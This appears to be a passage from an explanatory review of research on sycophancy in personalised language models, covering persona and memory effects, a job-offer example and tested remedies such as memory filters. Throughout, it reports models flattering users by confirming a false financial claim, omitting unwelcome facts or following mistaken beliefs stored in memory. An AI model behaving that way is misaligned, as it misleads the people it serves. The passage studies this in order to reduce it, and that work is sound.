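| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Deciding who was at fault | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Deciding who was at fault | Responsibility placed on the user | 50.3% |
| Debate, after the user disagrees | Openness to the user's position | 72.6% |

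With a persona, the models gave warmer advice but were also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's side. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation strengthens whatever behaviour fits the model's role, which is diagnosing the problem for an adviser and getting along with the user for a peer.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the role while keeping the question the same, so other differences between the tasks could account for the results. "Openness" in the debates also included hedging and asking questions, which a model can do without giving up its position. In ten-round debates, which used only Qwen3 235B, a persona alone did not make the model change sides significantly more often, but it did when the user's arguments drew on personal experience. The same happened when the model was supposed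 to help a user reach a long-term goal and the user kept pushing for an easier way, although that role is closer to an adviser's than a peer's.

The results on fault seem to contradict those of Jain and colleagues, who used posts from the same forum. A persona did not change how much responsibility the models placed on the user, whereas a memory profile made three models much less likely to find any fault. The memory prompt instructed the models to use the user's personality, which may explain some of the difference. If so, developers could reduce the problem by rewording the prompt while keeping the memory profile.

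Kelley and Riedl also gave the models law and philosophy questions with definite answers, along with a user's firm belief in a wrong answer. The stated belief lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and adding a persona for the user did not systematically lower it further.

### One request with a fact and a value in it

Many requests for advice involve both a belief that the model can check and a priority that it can't. Suppose the user with the better-paid job offer would take home $3,600 a month instead of $3,000, but pay $1,300 in rent instead of $1,000. The user writes that the higher rent would use up the whole raise, and asks whether they should therefore stay. The assistant's notes correctly suggest that this user puts their partner first.

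The claim about the money is false, because the user would have $2,300 left after rent instead of $2,000. How much $300 a month matters compared with living near a partner depends on the user's values. A model that flatters the user would confirm that the raise disappears and recommend staying. A model that serves the user's values might also recommend staying, but it would explain that staying costs $300 a month and that the relationship may well be worth more. It should give a user who puts career first the same figure but different advice.

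A developer could test for this by changing the profile while keeping the request the same. The recommendation may change, but the $300 figure should stay the same. It should also appear in the answer to the partner-first user, because a model can also flatter people by leaving out unwelcome facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore rate an omission as more agreeable than a neutral reply.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by three conditions: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image, the response moves towards it, and the move comes at the expense of independent judgment or needed correction. Both responses meet the first two conditions, but only the one that confirms the false claim meets the third.

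A model can also flatter someone about their values. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this separately from factual errors, using exaggerated value claims that invite agreement. If the user added that nobody who moves for money really loves their partner, the model could give weight to the relationship without endorsing that judgment of other people.

### Is all value personalisation a form of agreement?

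One objection to this distinction is that any response tailored to a user's values already agrees with the user. The user who put their partner first was leaning towards staying, and the model recommended staying. A response that gives weight to the relationship treats that priority as sound, even if every figure in it is correct.

A model can use the user's values to set priorities without changing the facts it reports. How much to give up for a relationship, for example, is largely for the user to decide, so a model that accepts the user's answer isn't deferring on something it knows more about. It can still point out a drawback, a risk or an option the user has missed. In MIT's account of the study, Jain similarly argues that there are many ways to personalise a model without making it overly agreeable.

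This reply works best for decisions about the user's own life. It is weaker for the political explanations, where a model could report only true facts and still keep choosing policies the user already likes. Someone who asks what the government could do about immigration is not asking which policy suits them. The reply also fails when people ask whether they treated a friend badly, because asking would be pointless if their own priorities decided the answer.

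### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to have the model consider, before answering, whether it needs the user's information. In PRISK, this nearly eliminated irrelevant personal details for some models, with Claude Haiku 4.5's score rising from 15.6 to 91.0. The remedy helped less with the other problems. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no user information, and its share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%.

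Bensal and colleagues changed the memory instead. They tried three remedies on Mem0, the worst of their three systems, and asked questions about long conversations to check that the memory still worked.

| Version of the memory | Misled on science and medicine | Misled on moral dilemmas | Recall questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
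| Notes that also cover the assistant's replies | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of the conversation instead of notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and did not reduce recall, so a memory can be useful without being this misleading. But the researchers do not recommend either the summaries or the notes as they stand. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, and the notes tended to record the assistant's correction as something the user believed. A better system would store both views and who held each one.

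Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested a filter that makes a distinction close to the one between values and beliefs. A model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and the question as objective or personal. The system then keeps the memory, drops it, or rewrites it with a note such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact". They tested the filter on *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which measures whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory when it should.

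Removing every memory reduced sycophancy most, but it also removed the information needed for legitimate personalisation. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy across the benchmark was 13.5% without memories and 44.0% with the filter. The filter also made all four models less likely to repeat a user's mistaken belief on factual questions. However, Sharma and colleagues could not show that the filter worked better than adding a suitable note to every memory.

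All four were small models from 2024, and they still struggled when a memory contradicted evidence they were given. Even with the filter, three of them followed the memory at least 80% of the time. Labelling something as only the user's belief often did not stop these models from relying on it.
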